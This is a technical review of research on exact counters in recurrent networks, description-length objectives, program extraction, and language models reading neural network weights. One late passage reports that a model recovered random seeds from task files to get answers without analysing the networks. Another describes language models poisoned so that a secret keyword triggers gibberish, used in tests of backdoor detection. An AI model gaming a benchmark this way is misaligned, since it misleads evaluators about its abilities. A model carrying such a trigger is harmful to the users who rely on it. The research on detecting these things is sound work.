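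Multiplying a stored value by −1 at each symbol would track whether the count is odd or even, because the value would switch between 1 and −1. The restriction to nonnegative multipliers rules this out in floating point. But 8-bit unsigned arithmetic usually keeps only the remainder after division by 256, so multiplying by 255 also switches between two values. It turns 1 into 255, and then 255 × 255 = 65,025, which is stored as 1. This does not give the network an unbounded counter for a^n b^n, but it does mean that a claim about what a design can count needs to specify the number format.

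Coarser arithmetic could stop a counter from leaking. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a self-loop of 0.9998 rounds to 1. This would remove the leak estimated for Lan and colleagues' trained LSTM, but the count would stick at 2,048. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid gate rounds to 1 once its input is above about 17, far less than the 127 in the golden network. None of these papers tests whether rounding a trained network this way extends its range.

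### Building the counter in

Another approach is to build in an exact counter and train the network only to use it. El-Naggar designed a module with two inputs, one for counting up and one for counting down. Each input has a threshold, and if both pass, the module uses the larger one. It changes its count by exactly 1 or leaves it unchanged. The count never goes below 0, but the module separately records how often it receives a signal to count down from 0, so the network can detect surplus closing brackets.

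Such a module has no useful slope for gradient descent, so El-Naggar defined the slopes by hand. For example, the slope of the count with respect to the "down" input is −1 if the count is above 0, and 0 otherwise. With the module as its only recurrent layer, a network trained on strings of 2 and 4 brackets averaged 85 percent accuracy on strings of up to 12, compared with 80 percent for the best conventional LSTM. But individual runs ranged from 50 percent (chance) to 100 percent. The module's count can't drift, so the failures came from networks that had not learned when to count up or down.

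A counter that is gradual during training can be easier to learn. In *Recurrent Neural Network based Counter Automata*, Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández built a network whose weights give the probabilities of moving between the states of a machine and of adding to or removing from a stack. The stack holds copies of a single symbol, so its height is a count. The network stores the probability that the height is 0, 1, 2 and so on. During training, a penalty on uncertainty pushes the probabilities of the machine's moves towards 0 or 1.

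These networks learned more slowly than an LSTM, but on a^n b^n, balanced brackets and the Tomita languages they became deterministic machines that a person can read. After training on brackets nested up to 13 deep, the networks stayed accurate at much greater depths, while the LSTM did not. The learned weights do not depend on the length of the list of probabilities, so one can lengthen the list for deeper strings without retraining. As with Zeng and colleagues' stack, the designers supplied the counter, and training found the rules for using it.

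The longest generalization in this line of work comes from moving the memory outside the network. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers that move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data record each symbol an expert program reads or writes and each move it makes, but not its internal state. These records contain much more information than pairs of problems and answers. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) notes that recurrent networks trained on such pairs generalize poorly to longer inputs.

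Controllers trained on 25 such records of binary addition and 250 of decimal addition, all with numbers of at most three digits, added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, without a wrong step. The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit, because an earlier network that did well on random numbers had failed on long runs of carries. Ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs also generalized to extremely long numbers on binary arithmetic. A GRU can do this despite its limited range because the grid stores the numbers and the controller needs only a few states.

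Papazov and colleagues also extracted a discrete controller from each trained controller. In one of their designs, each column of weights is a set of probabilities, so they can extract the discrete controller just by taking the most likely option in each column. They proved that the extracted controllers do the arithmetic correctly for numbers of any length. For the trained controllers, the proof needs further assumptions about stability, which they support with experiments.

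## Whether the objective or the search decides that a readable counter appears

Lan and colleagues evolved their networks using an unusual objective (description length) and an unusual search (a genetic algorithm), and either might explain the counters that appeared. The simplest way to separate their effects is to keep the search and change the objective.

### One search, five objectives

In 2022, Lan and colleagues ran the same genetic algorithm on a^n b^n, with the same settings and activation functions, under five objectives. One objective replaced the network's description length with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and another replaced it with an L2 penalty, the sum of their squares. The connections in the table include biases.

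| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Cross-entropy, training | Cross-entropy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| network length only | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| data fit only | 126 | 299 | 0.373 | infinite |
| data fit + L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
| data fit + L2 | 6 | 33 | 0.375 | infinite |
| data fit + network length | 1 | 7 | 0.381 | 0.258 |

When the objective measured only the network's length, the search removed everything from it. All outputs were zero, so each of the three symbols got the same probability and took log2 3 = 1.585 bits to encode.

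When the objective measured only fit, the network grew to 126 hidden units and picked up accidents of the sample. Its advantage of 0.008 bits per symbol over the one-unit network saves only about 30 bits over 500 strings, while encoding 299 connections takes more than 2,000 bits even at 7 bits each. On the test strings, it gave probability 0 to a symbol that occurred, which makes its cross-entropy infinite.

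The L1 network had only six hidden units, but there is no sign that it counted. Its 0.553 bits per symbol is slightly worse than the 0.516 of a network that assigns as many bits to each b as to each a. So the genetic algorithm does not produce a working counter by itself, even with step functions available. This evidence is narrow because Lan and colleagues ran each of the four alternatives once, on one language.

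### Scoring a correct network

Two years later, Lan and colleagues left the search out and compared the same LSTMs under different objectives. They used the golden network they had built by hand and others from their 3,360 training configurations. They also varied each network's weights along two random directions to look for lower losses nearby. The table gives the lowest training loss around each network, with L1 and L2 at a coefficient of 1.

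| Objective | Golden network (100% accurate) | Best trained network (77.3%) | Trained without early stopping (65.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| cross-entropy + L1 | 2,480 | 163 | 178 |
| cross-entropy + L2 | 372,000 | 420 | 569 |
| description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

Only description length ranks the golden network first. Cross-entropy alone is lowest for the least accurate network.

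The golden network does badly under L1 and L2 because its designers used the number 127 to hold the gates open. Even with 17, which would be enough in 32-bit arithmetic, its L2 loss would only drop to roughly 7,000, still far above 420. The weight penalties also favor networks that don't count. Near the golden network, the network with the lowest L2 loss had 99.87 percent accuracy, exactly what always predicting another b would give. The network with the lowest L1 loss got no predictable symbol right.

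The description-length result is less informative than it looks. Most of the golden network's weights are 0 or a multiple of 127, and a step in a random direction turns many of them into long fractions, so the golden network was almost certain to have the shortest description among nearby networks. A stricter test would compare it with networks that have equally short weights but count wrongly. The trained LSTM is also at a disadvantage, because nobody had tried to shorten its weights. Lan and colleagues concede that they did not search exhaustively and that a network with a better score but worse performance might exist.

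### Starting from the answer

Abudy and colleagues did search with description length as the objective, but they started the search for each language from a correct "golden" network. The six languages were a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n, Dyck-1, Dyck-2, nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and a toy English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

In one experiment the genetic algorithm could change anything, and each population started with one golden network among random ones. In another, every network started as a copy of the golden one, and mutations could change only weights and biases. The table gives the test gap, which is the percentage of extra bits the selected network needed for the test strings compared with the true probabilities. The gap can be negative because the test strings have a maximum length. The runs without a penalty still capped network size at three times the golden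 network's length.

| Language | What could change | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | everything | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| | weights only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| a^n b^n c^n | everything | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| | weights only | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | everything | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| | weights only | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
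| Dyck-2 | everything | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| | weights only | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| nested sums | everything | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| | weights only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| toy English | everything | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
| | weights only | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

Description length has the smallest gap, or ties for it, in every row. The search started with a correct network, so it can't have failed to find one. When it ended with a worse network, it did so because the objective gave that network a better score.

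A heavier L1 or L2 penalty would not have made the golden a^n b^n network win. The network that won under L1 had a smaller sum of weights than the golden one (5.46 against 7.00) and also fitted the training strings better (1,498 bits against 1,532), so it wins at any coefficient. The same holds under L2. However, if the golden network's counter goes up and down by 0.01 instead of 1, it counts just as well, and the network's sum of weights falls from 7 to about 4. This version would beat the L1 winner if the penalty were more than about 24 bits per unit of weight. L1 and L2 therefore do not rule out exact counting, but they add little penalty for many small weights that memorize the sample. The L1 winner takes 460 bits to write down, against 139 for the golden network.

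On a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n, the objective hardly mattered once the architecture was fixed. Without any penalty, the gap on a^n b^n fell from 13.0 percent to 0.2 percent when the search could no longer add units. As far as this test can show, limiting what the search could change preserved the counter about as well as the right objective did.

The test is not very sensitive to long strings. Abudy and colleagues weighted each test string by its probability, so all strings with n above 22 together carry about 1/2,600 of the weight. The L1 winner on a^n b^n had a gap of only 0.2 percent, yet it gave probability 0 to a symbol that does occur. A correction replaces such zeros with 10^-10, so each error of this kind adds 33 bits to the loss, and a gap of 0.2 percent allows an error in about one string in 5,000. If the errors occur on the longest strings, the network fails from about n = 25 onwards.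 For the two Dyck languages, the test contained no string longer than ten brackets.

Description length kept the golden networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and Dyck-1, which is also unsurprising because earlier searches under description length had produced them. The hand-built networks for the other three languages are a better test. When the search could change everything, it replaced all three with much shorter ones: 327 bits instead of 579 for Dyck-2, 431 instead of 967 for the sums, and 414 instead of 870 for toy English. The short toy English network gave probability 0 to at least one correct word. Description length selected approximations for Dyck-2 and toy English, although Abudy and colleagues conclude that it selects perfect solutions over approximations.

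They also describe this result as independent of the optimization algorithm, but their experiments can't show this because gradient descent can't minimize description length. They ran gradient descent with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty, starting from golden networks with smooth activation functions. All nine runs ended with a larger test gap than they started with. On Dyck-1, for example, the gap rose from 0.8 percent to 5.0 percent under L1, 4.4 percent under L2 and 1.0 percent without a penalty. The weights barely moved (under L1, the sum of their absolute values on a^n b^n fell from 56.86 to 56.17), so these runs show the direction of the drift but not where it would end.

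The same runs show a weakness of the coding scheme. Without a penalty, the a^n b^n network's description grew from about 274 bits to 5,524, while its test gap rose only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. A weight of 1.0001 behaves almost exactly like a weight of 1 but takes far more bits to encode, so being close to a simple network does not improve a network's score.

### The Dyck-2 stack

Starting a search from a known solution tests whether the search keeps that solution, but not whether it can find it. There is evidence on both questions for Dyck-2, which requires a network to remember the order of open brackets.

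In 2022, Lan and colleagues first built a Dyck-2 network by hand to make sure that a correct one existed. It stores the whole stack as one number in base 3, with the digit 2 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. To add a bracket, the network multiplies the number by 3 and adds the new digit. To remove one, it divides by 3 and drops the remainder. The remainder after division by 3 is the top of the stack. On ([()]) the number changes like this:

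| Symbol read | Stored number | In base 3 | Top digit | Closing bracket allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 2 | 2 | 2 | ) |
| [ | 7 | 21 | 1 | ] |
| ( | 23 | 212 | 2 | ) |
| ) | 7 | 21 | 1 | ] |
| ] | 2 | 2 | 2 | ) |
| ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

This is a memory unit but not a counter unit, because how much it changes depends on the value it already holds. Its value grows about threefold with each level, so a 32-bit floating-point number can hold at most 15 levels exactly, and a 64-bit number can hold at most 33.

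The hand-built network has 23 units, compared with 7 to 10 in the evolved networks for the other languages. It needs a function that returns the remainder after division by 3 and units that multiply their inputs, neither of which was available in the earlier searches. Lan and colleagues added both to the search, doubled the population and used 20,000 training strings. The best evolved network scored 148,497 bits in total, compared with 147,804 for the hand-built one. It gave illegal symbols a probability below 0.005 at 99.27 percent of steps, so it handled most strings but did not have a working stack.

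This failure came from the search rather than the objective, because a better-scoring network existed and the search did not find it. Lan and colleagues suggest that the problem may be deceptive, meaning that the steps towards the solution do not improve the score. A partial counter already predicts some strings better than no counter, but a stack may be useless until all its parts are in place.

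In 2025, Abudy and colleagues put the stack network into the starting population, and the search abandoned it:

| Network | Network length | Training strings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand-built stack | 579 | 2,121.53 | 2,700.53 |
| selected network | 327 | 2,130.28 | 2,457.28 |

This time the objective determined the result. The stack network encodes the training strings in 8.75 fewer bits, but the network itself takes 252 more bits to write down. The saving grows with the number of strings while the network's length stays fixed, so the stack network gives a shorter total only if the sample is more than about 252 / 8.75 ≈ 29 times as large. Abudy and colleagues used 500 strings, so the sample would need more than about 14,400.

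That estimate may be too high, because the smaller network had probably adapted to its training sample. On the test strings it was 2.0 percent worse than the optimum, or about 0.046 bits per string, which puts the break-even point near 5,400 strings. Both estimates fall between the 500 strings used in the 2025 study and the 20,000 used in the 2022 study. This explains how a correct stack could score better in one study and worse in the other, although the two studies compared it with different networks and used slightly different strings.

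A shorter exact network may exist. When mutations could change only the weights, the search cut the stack network from 579 bits to 490 without changing its fit. An exact network of less than about 336 bits would have won even on 500 strings, but nobody has found one that short or ruled it out.

### Approximate and differentiable description length

Missing the best score does not always harm prediction. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, worked out how large a miss is safe for a predictor that selects a new model after every symbol. They assume the true source is among the candidates. If the selected model is always within a fixed number of bits C of the best score, the total expected squared error stays finite however long the sequence runs, provided the score counts the model's length in full. If the model is only within a fixed percentage of the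 best score, the total error can be infinite, because the permitted miss grows with the data.

The 2022 Dyck-2 search missed by at least 693 bits, or about 0.5 percent. Li and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to 2^C, so for a miss of that size the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

A differentiable form of description length would allow gradient descent to minimize it directly. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built one for transformers. Each weight becomes a probability distribution instead of a single number, and a weight that need not be precise takes fewer bits. A shared mixture of bell curves encourages the weights to gather around a few values. They tested it on parity, where the network must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s:

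| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Training accuracy (%) | Accuracy on test strings unlike the training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | data fit only | – | 100 | 56.4 |
| random | description length | 2,800,000 | 100 | 60.4 |
| set by hand | description length | 870 | 100 | 100 |

The correct network has by far the better score, but gradient descent from a random start did not come close to it, so making the objective differentiable does not by itself solve the search problem. This resembles the 2022 Dyck-2 failure, with gradient descent in place of a genetic algorithm. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the mixture collapsing into a single bell curve, after which it no longer drew the weights towards separate values.

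Prequential coding transmits the data without writing down the network. Sender and receiver train identical networks as the data arrive and use the current predictions to encode each new item. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the resulting length depends on the learning algorithm and contains no separate term for the model's complexity. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the method's excess code length, or regret, is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights, but that description length is relative to the weights the algorithm tends to produce. If gradient descent often ends with a self-loop near 0.9998 and almost never at 1, the leaking counter would presumably get the shorter description. An objective of this kind therefore depends partly on the search, and it may not favour exact counters.

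Classical formulas for the complexity of a smooth model are no substitute either. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), they assume that different weights always give different predictions, which is false for neural networks. For example, doubling every step of the evolved a^n b^n counter changes none of its predictions.

All these methods depend on the choice of code. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any actual predictor corresponds to some description-length function, and so has some simplicity bias. Shaw and colleagues show that the shortest total description lengths under any two universal codes differ by at most a constant, whatever the data, but a constant of a few hundred bits would be larger than the 139-bit counter network.

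For a^n b^n, the exact code used to describe the networks makes little difference. The networks that Abudy and colleagues' search selected under the other objectives encoded the training strings in at most 41 fewer bits than the counter network did. The counter network therefore has the shortest total description under any code that describes it in at least 42 fewer bits than each of the others. Under the code used in the study, its description was about 290 to 460 bits shorter. On Dyck-2 with 500 strings, a different code could more easily change which network wins, for example one that gave stacks short descriptions.

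### When the objective leaves a tie

If the objective measures only fit to the training data and several networks fit equally well, the search decides between them. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) studies this case in linear recurrent networks large enough to store an entire training sequence. When the data are rich enough, all networks that fit them perfectly make the same predictions up to the training length. Their predictions can differ arbitrarily on longer sequences, because their recurrent weights can have almost any eigenvalues, which determine how fast stored values grow or shrink.

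The learning rate affected which solution gradient descent reached. Rates high enough to bring training to the edge of stability, where the steps are about as large as the loss surface allows, gave solutions that did worse on longer sequences. Within that range, higher rates gave larger eigenvalues and still worse results. These networks predicted noisy signals and did not count, but counters have the same problem, because short strings may not determine the self-loop weight precisely, and details of the training method can then affect its value.

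The search sometimes finds a general solution even when the objective scores a faulty one equally well. Papazov and colleagues, whose gradient-trained controllers add 5,000-digit numbers, put no penalty on description length. They built faulty controllers that match the expert on every input of the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. Networks with two or three times as many hidden dimensions as the expert has states were large enough to represent these faulty rules. Even so, five of six such configurations in each of two tasks, binary addition and binary multiplication, worked up to the longest numbers tested.

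The faulty controllers need 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, while the experts need 11 and 32. Gradient descent therefore found the rules with fewer states, although the objective did not reward using fewer. Papazov and colleagues leave the reason open. Their method also works beyond arithmetic. From a network with 4,335 weights, trained on 75 records of five Turing machines, they extracted a controller that provably simulates every binary Turing machine on every input.

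This is the strongest evidence that exact, readable rules do not require a description-length objective. But the training records gave the networks far more information than a^n b^n strings do. Papazov and colleagues also limited the size of most of their networks by hand, setting the number of hidden dimensions to the expert's number of states. The unbounded memory lay outside the network, so no counter unit had to arise inside it, and the result does not show that gradient descent would produce one.

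### What each factor explains

For a^n b^n, the objective best explains why the counter is a single readable unit. Under the other objectives that used the data, the same genetic algorithm produced networks with 6 to 126 hidden units, and none of them generalized. However, the objective only ranks the networks that the search generates, and the designers made exact counters easy to reach by supplying linear and ReLU units and weights written as fractions.

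The search explains the result when we know of a better-scoring network that it missed, as in the 2022 Dyck-2 run and the a^n b^n c^n run with 100 training strings. Lan and colleagues also attribute the imperfect a^n b^n c^n d^n network to the search, because more symbols mean more possible mutations, but they had no better-scoring network to support this explanation.

The amount of data explains much of the difference between counters and stacks. The a^n b^n counter saves enough bits in encoding the data to offset its own description length within about 50 strings, whereas the known stack network needs thousands. A search that perfectly minimized description length on a few hundred strings could therefore still return an exact counter for a^n b^n but only an approximation for Dyck-2.

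## How far symbolic reading extends beyond small evolved networks

Lan and colleagues could trace their networks by hand because each has one or two hidden units and a short description. Most networks have many more units, and gradient descent gives them weights that look random. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the reading, first with a purpose-built program and, since late 2026, with large language models.

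### Converting recurrent networks into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, a program that turns a trained recurrent network into Python code without human help. The tasks use lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers or bits, and binary addition is one of them. MIPS works in four stages:

1. Search for a small network that gradient descent can train to perfect test accuracy.
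2. Rewrite the weights in a standard, simpler form.
3. Translate each hidden state into bits or whole numbers.
4. Find a short formula for the next state and another for the output.

The second stage handles variables that lie along directions in the hidden state rather than in single units. If the hidden state updates linearly, an invertible matrix can give each such variable its own unit, and changing the other weights to match keeps the outputs the same. MIPS looks for the matrix that makes the hidden dimensions interact as little as possible. It then rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

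In the third stage, MIPS looks for two patterns in the hidden states, clusters and equal spacing. In binary addition, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS read as two bits, the output digit and the carry. It tries every way of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Equally spaced values can be read as whole numbers. For example, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS thus selects for short descriptions after training, whereas Lan and colleagues did so during the search.

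MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures occurred in converting the trained networks into programs.

The design of MIPS implies that it can fail in several ways. The number of possible cluster labellings grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A network that stores a count as a distance shrinking by a factor of 0.7 at each step has no equal spacing for MIPS to detect. The matrix method for separating variables does not apply if the hidden state changes by a nonlinear rule.

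A task counted as solved if the program gave the right answers, so the evidence for these programs is behavioural. A program can be more accurate than its network, because rounding the weights would remove a leak as small as the one estimated for Lan and colleagues' trained LSTM. Lists of 20 numbers are too short to reveal the difference.

### Language models that work on weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could read and write other networks' weights without training them, an ability they named weight-space programming. Given the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools, Astra recognized that the network played Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. Astra also wrote game-playing networks that beat networks trained for 100 million steps.

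Those game networks are feed-forward, so they do not test whether a language model can read a counter. A later benchmark, WEBench, includes recurrent networks. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani wrote 210 tasks on small networks for it (*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra received the weights and could write programs to analyse them. It could run the network at most 50 times and could not train anything.

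| What determines the right answer | Passed | Scored | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the weights alone | 448 | 448 | 100 |
| the weights and a stated statistical model | 256 | 271 | 94 |
| behaviour on real data that Astra did not see | 514 | 742 | 69 |
| all | 1,218 | 1,461 | 83 |

The total excludes 149 other misses because nobody had shown that a permitted method could solve those instances. Counting them as failures would lower the pass rate to 76 percent. The total also excludes instances where Astra got the answer from traces in the files. In early versions of some tasks, Astra recovered the random seed behind a network's starting weights 15 times. Knowing the seed can reveal the answer without any understanding of the network.

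### Counters and the Chinese remainder theorem

In one group of WEBench tasks, Astra must work out how many time steps each of a recurrent network's four outputs takes to repeat, a problem whose solution has four steps. The network has 23 ReLU units and runs without any input. It contains several counters, but they are not obvious from the weights because their units have been rescaled.

**Undoing the rescaling.** For any positive number d, ReLU(d·x) = d·ReLU(x), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by d and dividing its outgoing weights by d doesn't change the network's outputs. Astra used this to turn every weight into a whole number.

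**Recognizing the counters.** Two units are enough for a clock that sends a pulse every P steps:

r(t+1) = ReLU( r(t) + 1 − P·p(t) )

p(t+1) = ReLU( r(t) + 3 − P − P·p(t) )

With P = 3, starting from r = 1 and p = 0, the clock runs like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

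Unit r has a self-loop of 1 and a bias of 1, so it counts the steps until a pulse from p resets it to 0.

Some units fire only when two clocks pulse at the same step. If one clock pulses at steps 1, 5, 9, ... and another at steps 3, 9, 15, ..., they pulse together at step 9 and every 12 steps after that. If the second clock instead pulses at steps 2, 8, 14, ..., they never pulse together, because the first pulses only at odd steps and the second only at even ones. By the Chinese remainder theorem, clocks with periods m and n pulse together only if the greatest common divisor of m and n divides the difference between their first pulses. When it does, they pulse together once every k steps, where k is the least common multiple of m and n.

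**Multiplying along a chain.** In one network, clocks with periods 152 and 428 meet every 16,264 steps. (The description of this case prints "gcd" for this number, but it is the least common multiple.) Each meeting sends a pulse to the first of four chained counters, which pass on one pulse for every 488, 234, 66 and 220 they receive. The last output therefore repeats every

16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps.

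The 50 permitted runs would have covered only 51,200 steps in total. Astra gave the exact answer for all 20 networks without running any of them. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani prove the rules for the clocks, the counters and the meetings, and the networks compute without rounding, so the reading is proved. It covers networks with more than ten times as many hidden units as the evolved ones. But a program had written these counters into the weights, so Astra recovered an existing design, whereas nobody designed counters into the evolved networks.

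### A count that survives a million steps in a GRU

In another task, a GRU must reproduce the outputs of a counting network for up to 1,048,576 steps. A GRU's values are bounded, so it can't count indefinitely, but the counters in this task reset after at most a few hundred steps, so it can store a scaled-down count. This is difficult because the count passes through tanh at every step, which makes it slightly too small.

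In three instances, Astra stored the same count on several scales and combined them so that their errors cancelled. With two scales, s and 2s, the formula for reading back a count u is

F(u) = ( 8·tanh(su) − tanh(2su) ) / 6s

For small values, tanh(x) falls short of x by about x³/3, so doubling the scale makes the shortfall eight times as large. Subtracting the value at the doubled scale from eight times the value at the original scale cancels this error. With s = 0.01, a count of 20 is read back as 19.74 from the original scale alone and as 19.98 with the formula.

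With six scales, the count drifts by less than 0.0000003 over the whole run in exact arithmetic. Rounding raises this to about 0.00001 by Astra's own bound, and the network stays correct as long as the error is below 1/2. Astra had estimated only the largest error term, so the proof needs the bound that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added to be complete. Astra used different designs in the other 37 instances, most often digital counters made of gates whose values are exactly 0 or 1, and all 40 networks passed.

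### State machines compiled into weights

WEBench also has tasks that reverse extraction, in which Astra receives the table of a finite-state machine and must write a recurrent network that behaves like it. Astra's design uses two units per state, one for each bit the machine may just have read. At each step, a unit gains 1 if the previous state leads to the unit's state on the unit's bit, and loses 1 if the bit read at that step is not the unit's bit. ReLU then sets negative values to 0, so exactly one unit is 1.

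A machine that checks whether a word has an odd number of 1s has two states, even and odd. If it is in the even state and reads a 1, its four units change as follows:

| Unit | From the old state | From the next bit | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, after a 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| odd, after a 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| even, after a 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, after a 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The largest machines had 14 states and read words of 16 bits. The network received all the bits at once in scrambled form, so Astra also had to unscramble them and pass them along a chain of units, one place per step. All 25 networks passed a test on every possible word, which is as conclusive as a proof for words of a fixed length. In one instance Astra also proved, without running the network, that rounding could never change the output by more than 0.00000004.

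### What changes when the weights are learned

Astra passed about three quarters of the WEBench instances that involved networks with learned weights, though these instances also accounted for 241 of its 243 failures. In 228 of the failures, the right answer also depended on how the network behaves on photographs or other real data that Astra never saw, which the weights alone do not determine. Among instances with learned weights, Astra failed 6 percent when the answer did not depend on unseen data and 31 percent when it did. The benchmark cannot fully separate the two factors, because every task that supplies weights and depends on unseen data uses learned weights.

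Many of Astra's failures came from skipping a proof. In one group of tasks, Astra had to merge parts of two image classifiers. It found that the inputs, weights and biases of many ReLU units were never negative, so these units passed their sums through unchanged and Astra could replace them with a linear map. All 70 mergers passed. In another group, Astra made the same replacement without checking the signs. It relied on a behavioural test, which missed the error, as such tests often do. One merged network agreed with the originals on all 36 of Astra's test images but lost 13 points of accuracy on photographs.

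In the recurrent task closest to ordinary training, Astra had to merge two GRUs of 64 units each. About 16 units in each GRU came from training, and the researchers had built the other 48 to carry the same signals in both networks. Astra found that the activity of these 96 built units varied along only about 16 directions in total, so it stored those directions once and copied the trained units. All 70 merged networks passed a test on new sequences. Astra could therefore find a memory spread over many units, but this was again a memory that people had built into the network.

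Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29 of 30 instances from the tasks where Astra had done worst, compared with 13 for Astra. Part of the gain is probably chance, because the researchers chose the instances for Astra's poor results. A more direct test for counters would be to read a trained LSTM whose count leaks slightly, since the reader would have to find both the counter and its fault.

### Tracing, arithmetic and prior expectations

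A correct answer about a network does not prove that the reader followed its computation. To test this, Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. Several had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known image dataset in which classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude named the dataset and found this split in the output weights.

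Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found that these four belonged together, but it named the classes by their usual order, so every name was wrong. For example, it labeled output 2 as birds, although that output now represented airplanes. With the weights shuffled, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, but its confidence fell from 90 to 45 percent.

Ahmed concludes that Claude combined accurate local arithmetic with expectations about famous datasets, and finds no sign that it traced the computation through the middle layers. Claude's arithmetic was good enough for it to work out from stored statistics that training had stopped after about three steps in some networks. The study covers one model, mostly with a single run per condition.

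This result is compatible with WEBench. Astra could use software to analyse the weights, while Claude had only the text. The questions also differed, because the period of a clock can be worked out from the weights but the name of an output, such as "airplane", cannot.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, attributed the recognition of games to the first layer's input, which is a grid of labelled cells. Three lines of Python can therefore turn that layer's weights into a map of where the player and the moving objects appear. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, noted that the evidence from the original experiments varies in strength, with some results measured over thousands of trials and others based on three or four correct answers.

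Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tested Goedecke's point on new games. They first confirmed that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 name the original games every time, and that both fall to chance when the weights are shuffled. They then trained networks on three games of their own, and Astra recovered the layouts well. In a game where moles pop up from nine holes, it found all nine. For an earlier network that used only six holes, it found exactly those six.

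However, it mostly missed the rules. It did not identify that the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing, or that a spaceship in another game fires the obstacles. On the third game, it inferred in only one of three runs that the "up" and "down" actions must be shots, since the player never leaves its row. The equivalent for a^n b^n would be identifying which symbols reach the counter but not that it counts.

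Networks written by a language model were much easier to read. Astra's Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and its units act as switches. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Claude and Astra each translated the weights into a Python program without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. By contrast, a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning uses nearly all of its weights, most of which are small.

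Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits, a task for which no short program is known. Its networks were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 97 percent for trained networks. So Astra writes good networks when it has a program to translate, and those networks are easy to translate back into programs.

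A second benchmark, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), also gave uneven results. Its 42 tasks use networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights and are scored from 0 to 1. On reading tasks, where the models were not allowed to run the network, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93. But when the models had to tell impossible edits from difficult but possible ones, the Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. All the scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic check flagged counted as 0 until a person reviewed them.

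For larger networks, reading from raw weights is still shallow. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each, and poisoned one model in each pair so that a secret keyword made it write gibberish. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs, but it never found the keyword or described its effect.

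### Counting in large language models

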